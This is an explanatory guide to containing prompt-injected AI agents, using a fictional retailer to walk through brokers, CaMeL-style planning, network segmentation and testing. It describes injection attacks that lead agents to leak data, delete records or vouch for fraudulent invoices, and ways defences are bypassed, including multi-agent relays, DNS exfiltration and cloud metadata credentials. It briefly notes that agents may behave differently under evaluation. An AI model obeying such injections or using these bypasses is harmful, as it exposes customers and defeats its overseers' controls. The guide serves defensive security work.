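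Approval fails when people grant it by habit. Frontier Model Forum warns that users may ignore requests or passively click through them, which creates an illusion of oversight, and Meta mentions users who blindly confirm a warning. Neither says how often this happens, but the workload could explain why it would. If Larkfield's agent answered 1,000 tickets a day and an employee spent 30 seconds checking each reply, the checks would take more than eight hours. If one reply in 10,000 were malicious, the employee would see one about every ten days, after approving thousands of harmless ones.

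If Larkfield required approval only for refunds and there were 20 a day, checking them at 30 seconds each would take ten minutes, so the employee would have time to spend longer on each. Larkfield could also measure how often reviewers approve requests they should refuse by occasionally adding one, such as a refund for an order that doesn't exist.

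## Brokering the agent's requests to internal services

Scoping leaves Larkfield with two problems. The agent still handles credentials, which an injection could lead it to copy into a reply or an internal note. And the limit to one customer's records fails if the orders service can't check which customer a token is for. Larkfield can address both by putting a broker between the agent and the four services it needs. The broker is a program with no language model that holds the credentials and carries out only the requests its rules allow.

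### One request from start to finish

A customer files a ticket asking where his receipt scanner is. The model outputs a request to read the delivery for order 8812, and Larkfield's program sends the request to the broker with the task token, which identifies the agent and the ticket.

The broker verifies the token, then looks for "read delivery" in the list of operations that this agent may use. A request to delete the delivery would fail here because that operation isn't on the list. Next, the broker checks the arguments. It looks up who placed order 8812 and compares that person with the ticket's author, as recorded by the ticket system. A request for a competitor's delivery fails at this point. The broker ignores the ticket's text, so persuasive wording in the ticket doesn't affect the result.

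If the request passes, the broker adds a credential for the delivery service and makes the call. The agent never receives the credential, so it can't leak it. The service returns the whole delivery record, but the broker passes on only the status and expected date. It drops the delivery notes, which could carry another injection. The broker then logs the agent, the ticket, the operation, the arguments and the decision.

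A broker can also keep sensitive data away from the model. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent that has to send an invoice to a manager for approval. The broker stores the invoice and gives the agent a reference number and a short summary with the supplier, amount and due date. The agent can ask to send the invoice by quoting the number, but only the broker can use the number to retrieve the document. Fixed rules produce the summary and cut each text field to 512 characters. The summary still reveals some information by design, so a company has to decide what goes into it.

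Actions that change something need a further safeguard, because an injected agent might alter a request after the broker has approved it. SecureClaw writes the complete request *ρ*, including the caller, recipient and arguments, in a fixed format. It then computes *h* = HMAC(*k*, *ρ*), a short code that nobody can produce without the secret key *k*. The approval is valid only for that code. A separate program, the only one that can carry out the action, computes the code again from the request it receives. It refuses if the code differs, as it would if the agent had changed the recipient, or if the approval is too old or already used.

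Ma and Schmid tested this design with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. On AgentDojo, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 31.5 per cent to 0.6 per cent, or four of 629, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 70 to 61 per cent. The AgentLeak benchmark measures whether private data escapes through final answers, messages between agents or shared memory. Data leaked in 94 per cent of cases without a defence and 3 per cent with SecureClaw. Another defence, Faramesh, blocked every attack in a third benchmark, but on AgentLeak data leaked as often as with no defence. Checking actions is therefore not enough if the agent can read secrets and put them in a note for other agents.

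When SecureClaw refuses a request, it returns a fixed template with a reason code and a safe alternative, such as saving a draft. Larkfield's broker should return the same refusal whether an order belongs to someone else or doesn't exist. Otherwise an attacker could use the refusals to find out which order numbers are real.

### Where to put the check

A company can check the agent's requests in a proxy that handles the agent's web traffic, in a gateway in front of its MCP servers, or inside the agent's own program.

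Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes a proxy of this kind. The agent runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and makes a web request without a credential, which the proxy adds after the request leaves the sandbox. Vercel's firewall does the same, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*. A proxy works for any software that makes web requests, including a script the agent has just written.

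When the proxy adds credentials to every request, an attacker can't steal them but can still use them through the injected agent. The proxy therefore has to check what each request does, which can be difficult. A request to read the address `/deliveries/8812` is easy to judge, but many services accept every request at one address and read the operation from the body. For those services, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic and interpret each service's format.

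Requests are easier to filter at an MCP gateway because every MCP request names a tool and its arguments in a standard form. A rule that permits "read delivery" and nothing else takes one line. Runlayer sells such a gateway and lists connector permissions, policies and audit logs among its functions. However, a gateway can't control requests that don't pass through it, such as a shell command or a call to an MCP server that a developer set up privately. In April 2026, Cloudflare recommended rules for detecting these "shadow" servers.

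A policy engine inside the agent's program can use information that a proxy or gateway lacks. A gateway that receives a request to email a document has the recipient's address, but can't determine whether an employee typed it or a stranger's web page supplied it. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the release of FIDES, a policy engine for programs built with the company's Agent Framework. FIDES labels every piece of content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and the labels follow the content from one tool call to the next. But because the engine runs in the same program as the agent, an attacker who gets his own code to run there may be able to switch off the checks, whereas a gateway on another machine would keep working.

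Larkfield knows in advance which operations its agent needs, and the agent has no shell, so a gateway with a fixed list suits it best.

### Why a private connection is not a broker

In May 2026, Anthropic introduced MCP tunnels, which let agents on its servers use MCP servers inside a customer's private network. A customer can run the agent's tools on its own machines, but The Decoder's *Anthropic adds self-hosted sandboxes and MCP tunnels to Claude Managed Agents* reports that the loop driving the agent still runs on Anthropic's servers. The agent therefore needs a way into the customer's network.

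To set up a tunnel, Larkfield would install two programs. One opens an encrypted connection from Larkfield's network to Cloudflare's, which carries the traffic. The other is a proxy that checks that each request's destination is within an allowed range of addresses and forwards the request to the right MCP server. Because the connection is outbound, Larkfield wouldn't have to open its firewall to incoming connections. But Anthropic's *Architecture and components* explains that "outbound-only" describes the connection, not the requests. Once the connection is open, requests travel over it from Anthropic into Larkfield's network, and a firewall rule against incoming connections doesn't stop them.

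The tunnel prevents Cloudflare from reading the requests and other companies' agents from sending any, but it doesn't determine what a permitted agent may do. Anthropic's *MCP tunnels*, which still describes the feature as a research preview, says that the tunnel does not log in to the MCP servers and that customers are responsible for setting up OAuth on each server and restricting which systems the proxy and the servers can connect to. Similarly, permission to use OpenAI's tunnel product doesn't include permission to use custom MCP servers in ChatGPT.

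A tunnel lets the agent reach an internal server, but the server's tools and permissions determine what the agent can do there. Suppose Larkfield put an orders server behind a tunnel. If one of the server's tools accepted any database command, and its account could change every order, an injected agent could delete the orders of all 50,000 customers over a properly encrypted connection. If the server's only tool read one customer's orders, the agent could do nothing worse than that through the same tunnel.

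### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

Even with a broker, the model chooses its next operation after reading untrusted text. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, has the model choose the operations first. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains how the system grew out of the dual LLM pattern, which he proposed in 2023. In that pattern, a privileged model plans the work and can call tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted text. The privileged model never sees that text and refers to the quarantined model's results by name, so it can tell the program to display "email summary 1" without seeing what the summary contains.

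The DeepMind researchers found a gap in this pattern. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An injection in the notes can't change the plan, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The agent then follows the plan and sends the document to the attacker.

CaMeL's solution is to have the privileged model write the plan as a program in a restricted version of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from. At Larkfield, the trusted instruction would be to answer the current ticket, and the ticket's text would be untrusted. The privileged model might write this plan before any model has read the ticket:

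```
ticket = read_ticket(current_ticket)
topic = quarantined_model("Order, delivery or other?", ticket.text)
if topic == "order":
    facts = read_order(ticket.author)
elif topic == "delivery":
    facts = read_delivery(ticket.author)
else:
    facts = search_articles(ticket.text)
reply = quarantined_model("Answer the question", ticket.text, facts)
post_reply(current_ticket, reply)
```

An injection in the ticket reaches the quarantined model in the second line, but the model can return only one of three topics. At worst, it returns the wrong one, and the program looks up the author's order when he asked about a delivery. The injection can also change the wording of the reply, but it can't add a step to the plan or send the reply to anyone else.

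The interpreter tags every value with capabilities. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the two kinds: *Sources* records where the value came from, and *Readers* records who may see it. The ticket system supplies `ticket.author`, so Larkfield can treat it as trusted, while `ticket.text` comes from a stranger. A value derived from others takes on their restrictions, so `reply` is untrusted, and only someone who may read both the ticket and the facts may read it.

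Before each tool call, a short function called a policy checks the tags and allows or refuses the call. Larkfield's policy for `post_reply` could require that the reply's permitted readers include the ticket's author. If a mistake in the plan fetched another customer's order, the interpreter would block the reply without judging its wording. In Bob's case, a policy could refuse to send the document to an address taken from the notes, or ask the user first.

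### What CaMeL costs

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) compares CaMeL's published AgentDojo results with those of other defences, all using GPT-4o. Without a defence, the agent completed 83 per cent of tasks when nobody attacked it, and 58 per cent of attacks succeeded. With CaMeL, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 54 per cent of tasks. It also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

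Bhagwatkar and colleagues' own defence, a second model that removes suspicious instructions from tool outputs, also stopped every attack and completed 74 per cent of tasks. That looks like a better trade-off on this benchmark, but they argue that its attacks are too weak, and filters of this kind have often failed once attackers adapted. CaMeL's protection against new steps in the plan doesn't depend on how an attack is worded, so it should hold up better.

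CaMeL completes fewer tasks partly because the model has to plan without seeing the data. It needs to know the format of every tool's output in advance, and it can't plan a task whose steps are in the data, such as "do what this email asks". The policies also block some legitimate work. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. It completed 49, and its policies blocked at least 17. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning the policies on halved CaMeL's success rate on the benchmark's banking tasks. Someone also has to write and maintain the policies, and Willison admits he finds such rules hard to think through.

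Garby and colleagues also found gaps in the tracking. CaMeL doesn't always tag a value when a secret has influenced it by determining which steps run, and its tracking doesn't cover the code that restarts a failed plan. Garby and colleagues built a small programming language, LLMbda, whose interpreter comes with machine-checked proofs that labels limit the flow of information. An agent written in it did about as well on the banking tasks as CaMeL without policies, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The proofs assume correct labels, so they wouldn't help if Larkfield marked a stranger's text as trusted.

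### Simpler designs

CaMeL is the most elaborate of the six designs in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025). All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. The table lists the other five.

| Design | How it works | What an injection can still do |
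|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Get the model to pick the wrong action |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change the content of a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns, say, yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
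| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads untrusted text, and the planning model handles the results by name | Change a value, such as an address |
| Context minimisation | The program deletes the user's text before the model writes its answer | Influence the query that the model made from the text |

For a customer-service chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the action selector and context minimisation. With an action selector, Larkfield's model would read a ticket and choose a standard response, such as a link to the customer's last order or directions for changing a password. An injection could at most cause its author to receive the wrong response. With context minimisation, the model would turn the ticket into a search of the help articles, and the program would remove the ticket from the model's context before the model wrote an answer from the results.

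Neither design would help much when a customer asks why his second scanner cost more than his first. Larkfield could use the action selector for routine tickets and a CaMeL-style plan for questions about orders, and leave the rest to its employees.

### Improvements by late 2026

FIDES, which Microsoft released in May 2026, is closely related to CaMeL. It has the planning model produce one step at a time instead of a complete program, and hides untrusted tool results from that model. Microsoft has also described prototypes that apply the same kind of tracking to GitHub's command-line coding assistant and to MCP.

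*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together. The researchers built a system in which an orchestrator gets information on job applicants from a database agent and has a notification agent send a summary to a colleague. All three agents ran CaMeL, but text planted in the database still got the notification agent to email the summary to an outsider as well. The orchestrator never showed the text to its own planning model, but it pasted the text into the notification agent's instructions, which that agent treated as trusted.

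They also prove that this problem affects any system in which a tool returns untrusted text and agents may put tool output into the instructions they give one another. Some user request will then make the system's actions depend on that text. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into instructions and data. The interpreter ensures that the instructions contain nothing derived from a tool's output, and the receiving agent's planning model can't read the data. Larkfield would need a similar separation for the notes its support agent writes to its coding agent.

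Across five models, an average of 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent ran it separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. On a benchmark of professional tasks, running CaMeL on each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average and by less than one point for the strongest two. Better models therefore seem to lose less performance when they run CaMeL. However, Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all these tests without policies, which account for a large part of the performance lost with CaMeL.

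*CaMeLoT* adds a check on the whole plan before any of it runs. Larkfield might want every ticket the agent opens to end in a reply or a handover to an employee, so that an injection can't make the agent drop a complaint. CaMeL's policies examine one tool call at a time, so they can't easily express this rule. Nikolaou and colleagues convert the plan into a map of its possible paths, then use a program called a model checker to test the rule on every path. If a path breaks the rule, the planning model receives that path as an example and revises the plan. The method could fully reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for AgentDojo. Most of the others depend on facts known only when the plan runs, such as who can currently open a shared file.

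CaMeL works less well for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write out a response to every situation it might meet, and the resulting agent kept at most 57 per cent of the leading models' performance. An attacker could still trick the model that reads the screen into taking a harmful branch of the plan, for example by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice. A policy can't easily prevent this, because a click at some point on a screen has no fixed meaning. If one of Larkfield's services has only a web page for staff, Larkfield would do better to write a small program that offers the agent one named operation than to let the agent use the page.

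### The effect on Larkfield's total

Larkfield's broker allows the support agent five operations:

| Operation | Records it covers |
|---|---|
| Read ticket | The ticket the agent is working on |
| Post reply | The same ticket |
| Read order | The ticket author's orders |
| Read delivery | The ticket author's deliveries |
| Search articles | Published help articles |

An injected agent can use the broker to read the records of only one customer out of 50,000, and can write only to that customer. The task credentials were meant to impose the same limit, but the broker enforces it even if the orders service can't. The broker also leaves the agent without a credential for any of the four services.

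The number of exposed services is still 36, because the agent can reach the 32 it doesn't need without going through the broker. The number will fall to four only when Larkfield blocks those direct routes.

### Dangers of the broker itself

A broker concentrates credentials. If all four of Larkfield's agents used the same one, it would hold the credentials for source code and for customers' orders and credits, and an attacker who took it over would gain more than from any single agent. Ma and Schmid state that SecureClaw's guarantees do not hold if its trusted components are compromised. Larkfield can limit the loss by running a separate broker for each agent, so that the one for support tickets has no access to source code. It can also give the support-ticket broker read-only credentials for orders and deliveries. A mistake in a broker's rules affects every request, so Larkfield has to test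 the rules too.

The broker can also become a confused deputy, because its credential for the orders service covers all 50,000 customers, although each request should concern only one. As with the task token, the broker has to get the customer's identity from the ticket system's records, not from the model. It has to read the ticket ID from the token, because an injected model could supply the ID of another customer's ticket.

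A broker can't tell whether permitted content is harmful. Suppose a customer receives a fraudulent invoice by email that appears to come from Larkfield. He pastes the email into a ticket and asks whether it is genuine, and an injection in the email makes the agent answer yes. The agent has read the right ticket and replied to the right person, so the broker allows both actions, and the customer pays the fraudster. CaMeL wouldn't prevent this either, because the quarantined model reads the email and writes the reply. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues likewise acknowledge that an injection can alter the text of an email that the plan allows.

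Larkfield could have the broker reject any reply with bank details or a link to another company's website, but a reply that only confirms the invoice would pass. It would be safer to have employees answer questions about whether a message is genuine, or to send a standard reply telling the customer to check the invoice in his account.

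## Segmenting the network around the agent

With scoping and a broker in place, Larkfield's support agent could still use 36 services, because it could bypass the broker and connect directly to 32 that it didn't need. Segmentation closes those direct routes. A firewall or similar program blocks any connection the agent tries to open unless its destination is on a list of permitted ones.

### From a separate zone to rules for each program

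The coarsest form of segmentation is a separate zone. Larkfield could move its four agents to their own part of the network and put a firewall between them and the 200 services. *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), calls this macrosegmentation. The zone's firewall rules have to allow every destination that any of the four agents needs, so the support agent could connect to the source code because the coding agent has to. The agents could also connect to one another.

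Microsegmentation makes the segments much smaller, so each agent can have its own list. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment that works this way. Its research agents can connect to Anthropic's models, GitHub and the project tracker Linear, and its operations agents to Anthropic's models, Slack and Telegram. CISA warns that small segments are harder to develop and maintain, though large ones may need extra protection against lateral movement.

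A rule can also name the program that opens the connection. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to enforce least-privilege network access* (2026) describes such rules in OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for running agents. Each rule lists destinations and the programs that may contact them, and OpenShell refuses a connection unless its destination and program match the same rule. Larkfield's coding agent could then use its package installer to fetch software from a public registry, but a script the agent had just written could not. OpenShell can also decrypt web requests and allow, for example, reading from an address but not writing to it.

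These rules don't control what the agent does with a permitted program, so an injection could still make the coding agent install a malicious package. They would also add little protection for the support agent, which runs as a single program and has no shell.

Even a single permitted destination may offer more than a task needs. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes training sandboxes in which a model must sometimes repair published software. The model needs public registries for other packages, but those registries also hold the corrected version of that software. The sandboxes' rules therefore block the software and its variants before allowing the rest of the registry.

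### Why the default has to be refusal

If the firewall refuses everything that isn't on the list, the agent can't reach a new service unless somebody adds it to the list. If Larkfield instead permitted everything except the 196 services that the support agent doesn't need, the agent could reach service 201 as soon as somebody set it up.

Mistakes are also easier to notice when the network refuses connections by default. If Larkfield leaves a necessary service off a list of permitted destinations, a task fails and somebody complains, but leaving a sensitive service off a list of blocked destinations causes no failure that would reveal the mistake. CISA describes zero trust, a security approach that assumes attackers are already inside the network, as a move from "allow by default" to "deny by default".

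The default has to cover internal traffic too. Blocking the internet would stop the agent from sending data to an attacker's website, but Larkfield's total would stay at 36, because all of those services are internal. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) proposes a stricter design for agents on Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. The design refuses traffic in both directions by default. An agent can contact only the name service, a gateway that handles its requests, and a short list of outside hosts, typically just the one that runs the model. It has no route to the server that controls Kubernetes.

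Name lookups need their own rule. Before a program connects to a named host, it gets the host's address from a name server, which may forward the query to other servers on the public internet. Companies often leave this route open because so much software depends on it, and *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) shows that data can leave through it even when strict rules cover everything else. Larkfield could set the agent's name server to answer queries only for hosts on the list and forward none. If the agent has only one destination, Larkfield can put that address in the agent's settings and turn lookups off.

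Cloud metadata services are easy to overlook because they don't appear on a map of the company's network. A machine rented from a cloud provider can usually request information about itself from a local address, and the response may include temporary credentials for the machine's account. These credentials add to the blast radius, but an inventory of tools or files wouldn't include them. The request may never pass through the company's firewall, so Larkfield should block it on the machine or give the machine an account with no rights.

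### Cloudflare Mesh

Products that connect agents to private networks don't always block connections by default. Cloudflare Mesh, released in April 2026, joins a company's servers, laptops and phones into one private network. Each gets a private address, and any participant can reach any other, according to Cloudflare's launch note (2026). An agent on the network can also discover resources that nobody has set up for it.

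Agents can also run on Cloudflare's platform, in programs called Workers. A developer connects a Worker to Mesh with a binding, a configuration entry that gives the program access to something outside it. A single binding gives the Worker access to the whole Mesh, including any internal host, with "no pre-registration required", according to a comment in Cloudflare's sample code. If Larkfield put all 200 services on Mesh and ran its support agent in a Worker with this binding, the agent could connect to all 200, as it could before Larkfield restricted anything.

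Cloudflare Tunnel carries traffic in one direction, from Cloudflare to specific private services. A tunnel that led only to Larkfield's broker would limit the agent to that one destination. Larkfield would still have to check where the tunnel led, because Cloudflare's sample code also uses a tunnel to reach a private network in another company's cloud.

Mesh does offer protection, because all of its traffic passes through Cloudflare's network, where a filter called Gateway can apply the company's rules to every connection. But the company has to write those rules, and Cloudflare suggests starting with simple connectivity and turning on Gateway policies later, when the company needs filtering. Rules already written for employees apply to agents automatically, which Cloudflare presents as an advantage. This helps if the rule blocks a malicious website, but it helps less with internal access,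 because a developer may need 60 services when the coding agent on his laptop needs two.

At launch, Gateway could identify the laptop that a request came from, but not whether the developer or the coding agent had made it. A Gateway rule that blocked the agent from contacting a database would also have blocked the developer. Similarly, a service that received a request from a Worker couldn't identify which agent had sent it or who had authorised it.

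Cloudflare's press release, reprinted by Pipeline, claimed that every agent in Mesh has a distinct identity, but Cloudflare's blog post lists agent identities among features still under development. The list of changes to Mesh published by Cloudflare (2026) did not include them as of 9 July. By then, Cloudflare had added another promised feature, routing by a service's name instead of its address, and had applied Gateway's rules to internet traffic that Workers send through the Mesh binding. It had also introduced permissions for individual Mesh nodes, but these control which administrators can manage a node, not which agents can use it.

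According to Cloudflare's documentation from late August, Gateway rules can also depend on how traffic arrives. A rule can treat traffic from a laptop differently from traffic that comes through a portal for MCP servers, but it still can't identify an individual agent. A company can get around this by giving the agent its own machine and writing rules for that machine's address.

### Google's perimeter

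Google's VPC Service Controls lets a company set a perimeter around its Google Cloud resources and control what crosses it. In *Securing agentic AI with perimeter guardrails*, Bhangale (2026), a product manager at Google Cloud, announced that the perimeter's rules could now refer to a single agent or a group of agents, so a company can cut off a compromised agent without affecting anyone else. A rule can also depend on which MCP tool the agent calls and whether that tool is marked as read-only, though relying on the read-only mark gives no protection if the mark is wrong.

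The perimeter can also block transfers that an ordinary list of allowed hosts would permit. Suppose an injected agent tries to copy a company's data from BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, into an attacker's BigQuery project. A firewall that permits BigQuery would allow this, because the attacker's project is part of the same service. VPC Service Controls checks which project will receive the data and refuses the copy because that project is outside the perimeter.

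| Product | What its rules can refer to | What happens without a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare Mesh, by August 2026 | Device, address, how the traffic arrives | Any participant can reach any other |
| NVIDIA OpenShell | Destination, calling program, web address and type of request | OpenShell refuses the connection |
| Google VPC Service Controls | Agent, destination resource, MCP tool | Data cannot leave the perimeter |

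### Independent measurements

The vendors' descriptions explain what these products do but give no evidence of how well they contain an attack. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested network rules against injection directly. The eBay researchers asked an agent to summarise web pages containing hidden instructions to send out confidential data from its conversation. In 480 runs, the agent sent the data about 89 per cent of the time, and checks on its final answer missed 95 per cent of the successful attacks. Defences written into the prompt gave limited protection, while network controls, such as a list of permitted domains, worked considerably better.

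The agent used a small, older model, so the 89 per cent figure is a poor guide to current ones. The result for the list should carry over better, because the list works the same way whatever the model does. *The Framing Gap* (2026) contrasts the list with filters that read outgoing messages. An attacker can disguise a secret so that such a filter doesn't recognise it, but a rule about destinations doesn't depend on the content. Lan and colleagues found that splitting a secret across several requests also defeated simple content filters.

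The evidence for whole networks is weaker. In *Towards a Zero-Trust Micro-segmentation Network Security Strategy*, Basta, Ikram and colleagues (2021) used data from a university and a life-care organisation to calculate that microsegmentation improved exposure and resistance to attack by 60 to 90 per cent. However, they compared the segmented networks with imaginary ones in which every machine could connect to every other, which would overstate the benefit for a company that already has some internal firewalls. They calculated resistance to attack only for the university, using MulVAL, the tool whose predictions did badly in Sommestad and Sandström's exercise. One of the four researchers worked for ditno, which sells microsegmentation.

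Companies also lack a standard way to measure how segmented they are. *How segmented is my network?* (Dube, 2026) proposes using the share of all pairs of machines that cannot connect directly. Testing 97 random pairs estimates this share to within 10 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, however large the network is. The measure is useful for tracking segmentation across a whole company, but not for judging one agent. If Larkfield's agent and its 200 services could all connect to one another, there would be 20,100 connected pairs. Limiting the agent to four services would block 196 of them, about 1 per cent, far less than the 10-point margin of error. The measure also does not account for attacks that pass through several machines, which Larkfield's own calculation includes.

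### Whether identity rules make network rules unnecessary

CISA considers it outdated to trust a program because of its location on the network. Some engineers go further and argue that if every service checks who is calling, it no longer matters who can connect.

Larkfield's numbers support them up to a point. If the 12 services that require no login began to require one, the agent would also lose the passwords in the wiki, and the total would fall from 36 to four without any firewall rules. Identity rules can also limit the agent to one customer's orders, which a list of destinations can't do. In *Securing Sideways*, Schroder and Park (2025) make the related argument that confining stolen credentials to one tier of Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing a company's accounts, can halt lateral movement.

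Network rules are useful because Larkfield can't count on 200 services to check every caller correctly. Twelve of them didn't check at all, and an attacker can sometimes exploit a flaw in a service without logging in. One firewall rule protects every service behind it, including those that nobody has inspected. John Kindervag, who created the zero-trust approach, wrote that all future networks would need to be segmented by default, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *What to expect when starting out with microsegmentation*. NSA's *Advancing Zero Trust Maturity Throughout the Network and Environment Pillar* (2024) also recommends segmentation to contain intrusions.

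Vendors add that identity checks don't detect a hijacked agent, because the agent is using rights it legitimately has. In *Using Microsegmentation to Contain Autonomous AI Agents*, Abrams (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads customer data with one permitted tool and emails it out with another. Abrams, who markets segmentation software for Akamai, recommends keeping the systems that send data out separate from those that store it. His example supports segmentation less than he suggests, because the agent has to connect to both to do its job and can still carry data from one to the other.

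A better argument for network rules is that identity checks depend on the service receiving the request. An attacker's own server will accept whatever the agent sends, so only a rule on outgoing traffic can stop the agent from sending data there. Larkfield therefore needs network rules to block unknown destinations and identity rules to limit what the agent does at known ones. In practice, the two kinds of rules are becoming less distinct. Google's perimeter rules name agents, and CISA's version of microsegmentation uses the caller's identity and device as well as the network address.

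### The effect on Larkfield's total

Suppose Larkfield had used segmentation alone, leaving the support agent on the shared account with no broker. The firewall lets the agent connect only to tickets, orders, deliveries and help articles. The agent may still find a password in an old ticket, but it can't connect to the system that accepts it, so the blast radius is four services, far fewer than the 36 left by scoping. But the shared account still allows the agent to read, change and delete the records of all 50,000 customers, so segmentation doesn't reduce the worst damage an injection could do to those records.

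Suppose Larkfield uses all three measures and makes the broker the agent's only permitted destination. The agent's program also has to contact the vendor that hosts its model, so the broker forwards those requests and adds Larkfield's key. OpenShell can similarly remove any credentials the agent supplies and insert the company's own, according to NVIDIA's *What is the best way to limit blast radius from prompt injection* (2026). Without this replacement, an attacker could give the agent a key to his own account with the same vendor and collect the data there.

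Apart from using the model, the agent can then carry out the broker's five operations and nothing else.

| Measures | What the agent can connect to | Services it can use | Its rights in the four services it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All 200 services | 122 | Read, change and delete the records of 50,000 customers |
| Segmentation alone | 4 services | 4 | Read, change and delete the records of 50,000 customers |
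| Scoping and brokering | All 200 services and the broker | 36 | Five operations, limited to one customer's records and published articles |
| All three | The broker | 4, through the broker | Five operations, limited to one customer's records and published articles |

These totals assume that the agent can't run commands on the machines it connects to. An attacker who used the agent to exploit a flaw in the broker could connect to anything the broker's machine could reach. Larkfield should therefore give the broker its own list of allowed destinations, limited to the four services and the model's vendor, and restrict the four services' outgoing connections too.

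### What segmentation cannot stop

A permitted service can relay data to a destination that the firewall would block the agent from reaching directly. Suppose the agent that writes Larkfield's weekly summaries emails them to managers. The firewall has to let the agent connect to the mail server, but the mail server will deliver to any address. An injection could make the agent send the summary to an outsider over an allowed connection. To prevent this, Larkfield would have to restrict the recipients at the mail server or in a broker.

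*Caging the Agents* claims that its lists of approved destinations would have prevented an incident in Shapira and colleagues' study, in which an agent sent damaging messages to its entire mailing list. The lists would have blocked those messages only if the agent had needed an unapproved mail server to send them. The paper's deployment also allows its operations agents to contact Telegram, where an attacker can easily open an account.

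Segmentation also can't stop injected text from spreading through internal notes that other agents read, because the notes travel over connections to the ticket service that the firewall permits. The broker currently blocks this route because writing a note isn't one of its five operations. Larkfield should consider who reads the notes before it adds a sixth operation.

### Upkeep and broken tasks

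Segmentation projects often stall because nobody knows exactly which systems need to communicate. *Why Network Segmentation Projects Fail* (Dube, 2026) reports a survey of 400 US security practitioners who had worked on failed projects. They rated their agreement with 12 possible causes on a scale from 1 to 5. Fear of outages averaged highest at 4.2, while several others, including unknown traffic and the manual work of maintaining rules, averaged 4.1. No cause averaged below 3.8, so no main cause stands out. The survey covered only failed projects, so it doesn't show how often projects fail.

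Dube, who works for the network equipment maker Cisco, found that the projects with the broadest failures were more likely to have included campus networks. Larkfield can start much smaller by isolating one agent behind a broker, which doesn't require working out how all 200 services communicate.

The lists still need maintenance. Outside services often change their network addresses, so a rule based on addresses may block a legitimate connection. *Caging the Agents* mentions this problem, along with the work of managing temporary exceptions for agents under development. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends rules based on names, which keep working when an address changes. The support agent's list rarely has to change because the broker is its only destination. If Larkfield moves the delivery service to another machine, it updates only the broker's list.

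CISA suggests first running new rules in a permissive mode, which reports violations without blocking them, to avoid breaking tasks at launch. The sandboxes in *Avalon-M1* have a similar mode. For OpenShell, NVIDIA instead suggests starting with a minimal list and adding destinations from the log of refused connections. Either way, an administrator has to review the log critically. If an injection makes the agent probe 30 machines, those attempts will appear in the log next to the one service that Larkfield forgot to list, and approving every entry would give the attacker the access he sought.

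Connections made under old rules may also stay open after the rules change. When a sandbox in *Avalon-M1* switches from its setup rules to the agent's stricter ones, it closes every connection made under the old rules before the agent runs its first command. Larkfield should do the same whenever it narrows a list, or an injected agent could keep using a connection that the new rules forbid.

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, observe that tighter containment also reduces what an agent can do. The support agent loses little, because its work already goes through the broker. The coding agent would lose more, since it needs packages and documentation from the internet. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* proposes sending that traffic through a proxy that inspects it, and also requiring approval. Larkfield could instead keep copies of approved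 packages on its own network, but the coding agent would then have to wait whenever it needed an unapproved package.

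## Testing the limits and responding to a breach

Larkfield's total stays at four services only if the firewall and the broker work as intended. One mistyped rule could raise the total again, so Larkfield has to test the limits and plan what to do if one fails.

### Replacing the model with a script

Larkfield can test the limits more reliably by leaving the model out than by filing tickets that contain injections and seeing what the agent does. Leaving the model out follows David C's rule of assuming that the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools. If the model ignores the injections in the tickets, Larkfield learns only how one model responded to a few tickets, and the limits behind the model might not work at all. ASD's ACSC also warns that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation.

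Larkfield builds an isolated copy of the agent's environment. The copy has the same firewall rules, broker and agent account, but its customers are invented and its passwords work nowhere else. A simple program stands in for each of the 200 services, with the same address and login settings. Larkfield then replaces the model with a script that outputs tool requests in the format the agent's program expects.

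The script first requests every operation on every service through the broker, including operations missing from the agent's list of tools. For the five permitted operations, it also varies the arguments, requesting an order that belongs to the ticket's author, one that belongs to another customer and one that doesn't exist. It then bypasses the broker and tries to connect directly to all 200 services, the other three agents, the name server, the cloud metadata service and a stand-in for an outside website. If each service has five kinds of operation, this comes to about 1,000 requests through the broker and just over 200 direct connections, which a script can finish in minutes.

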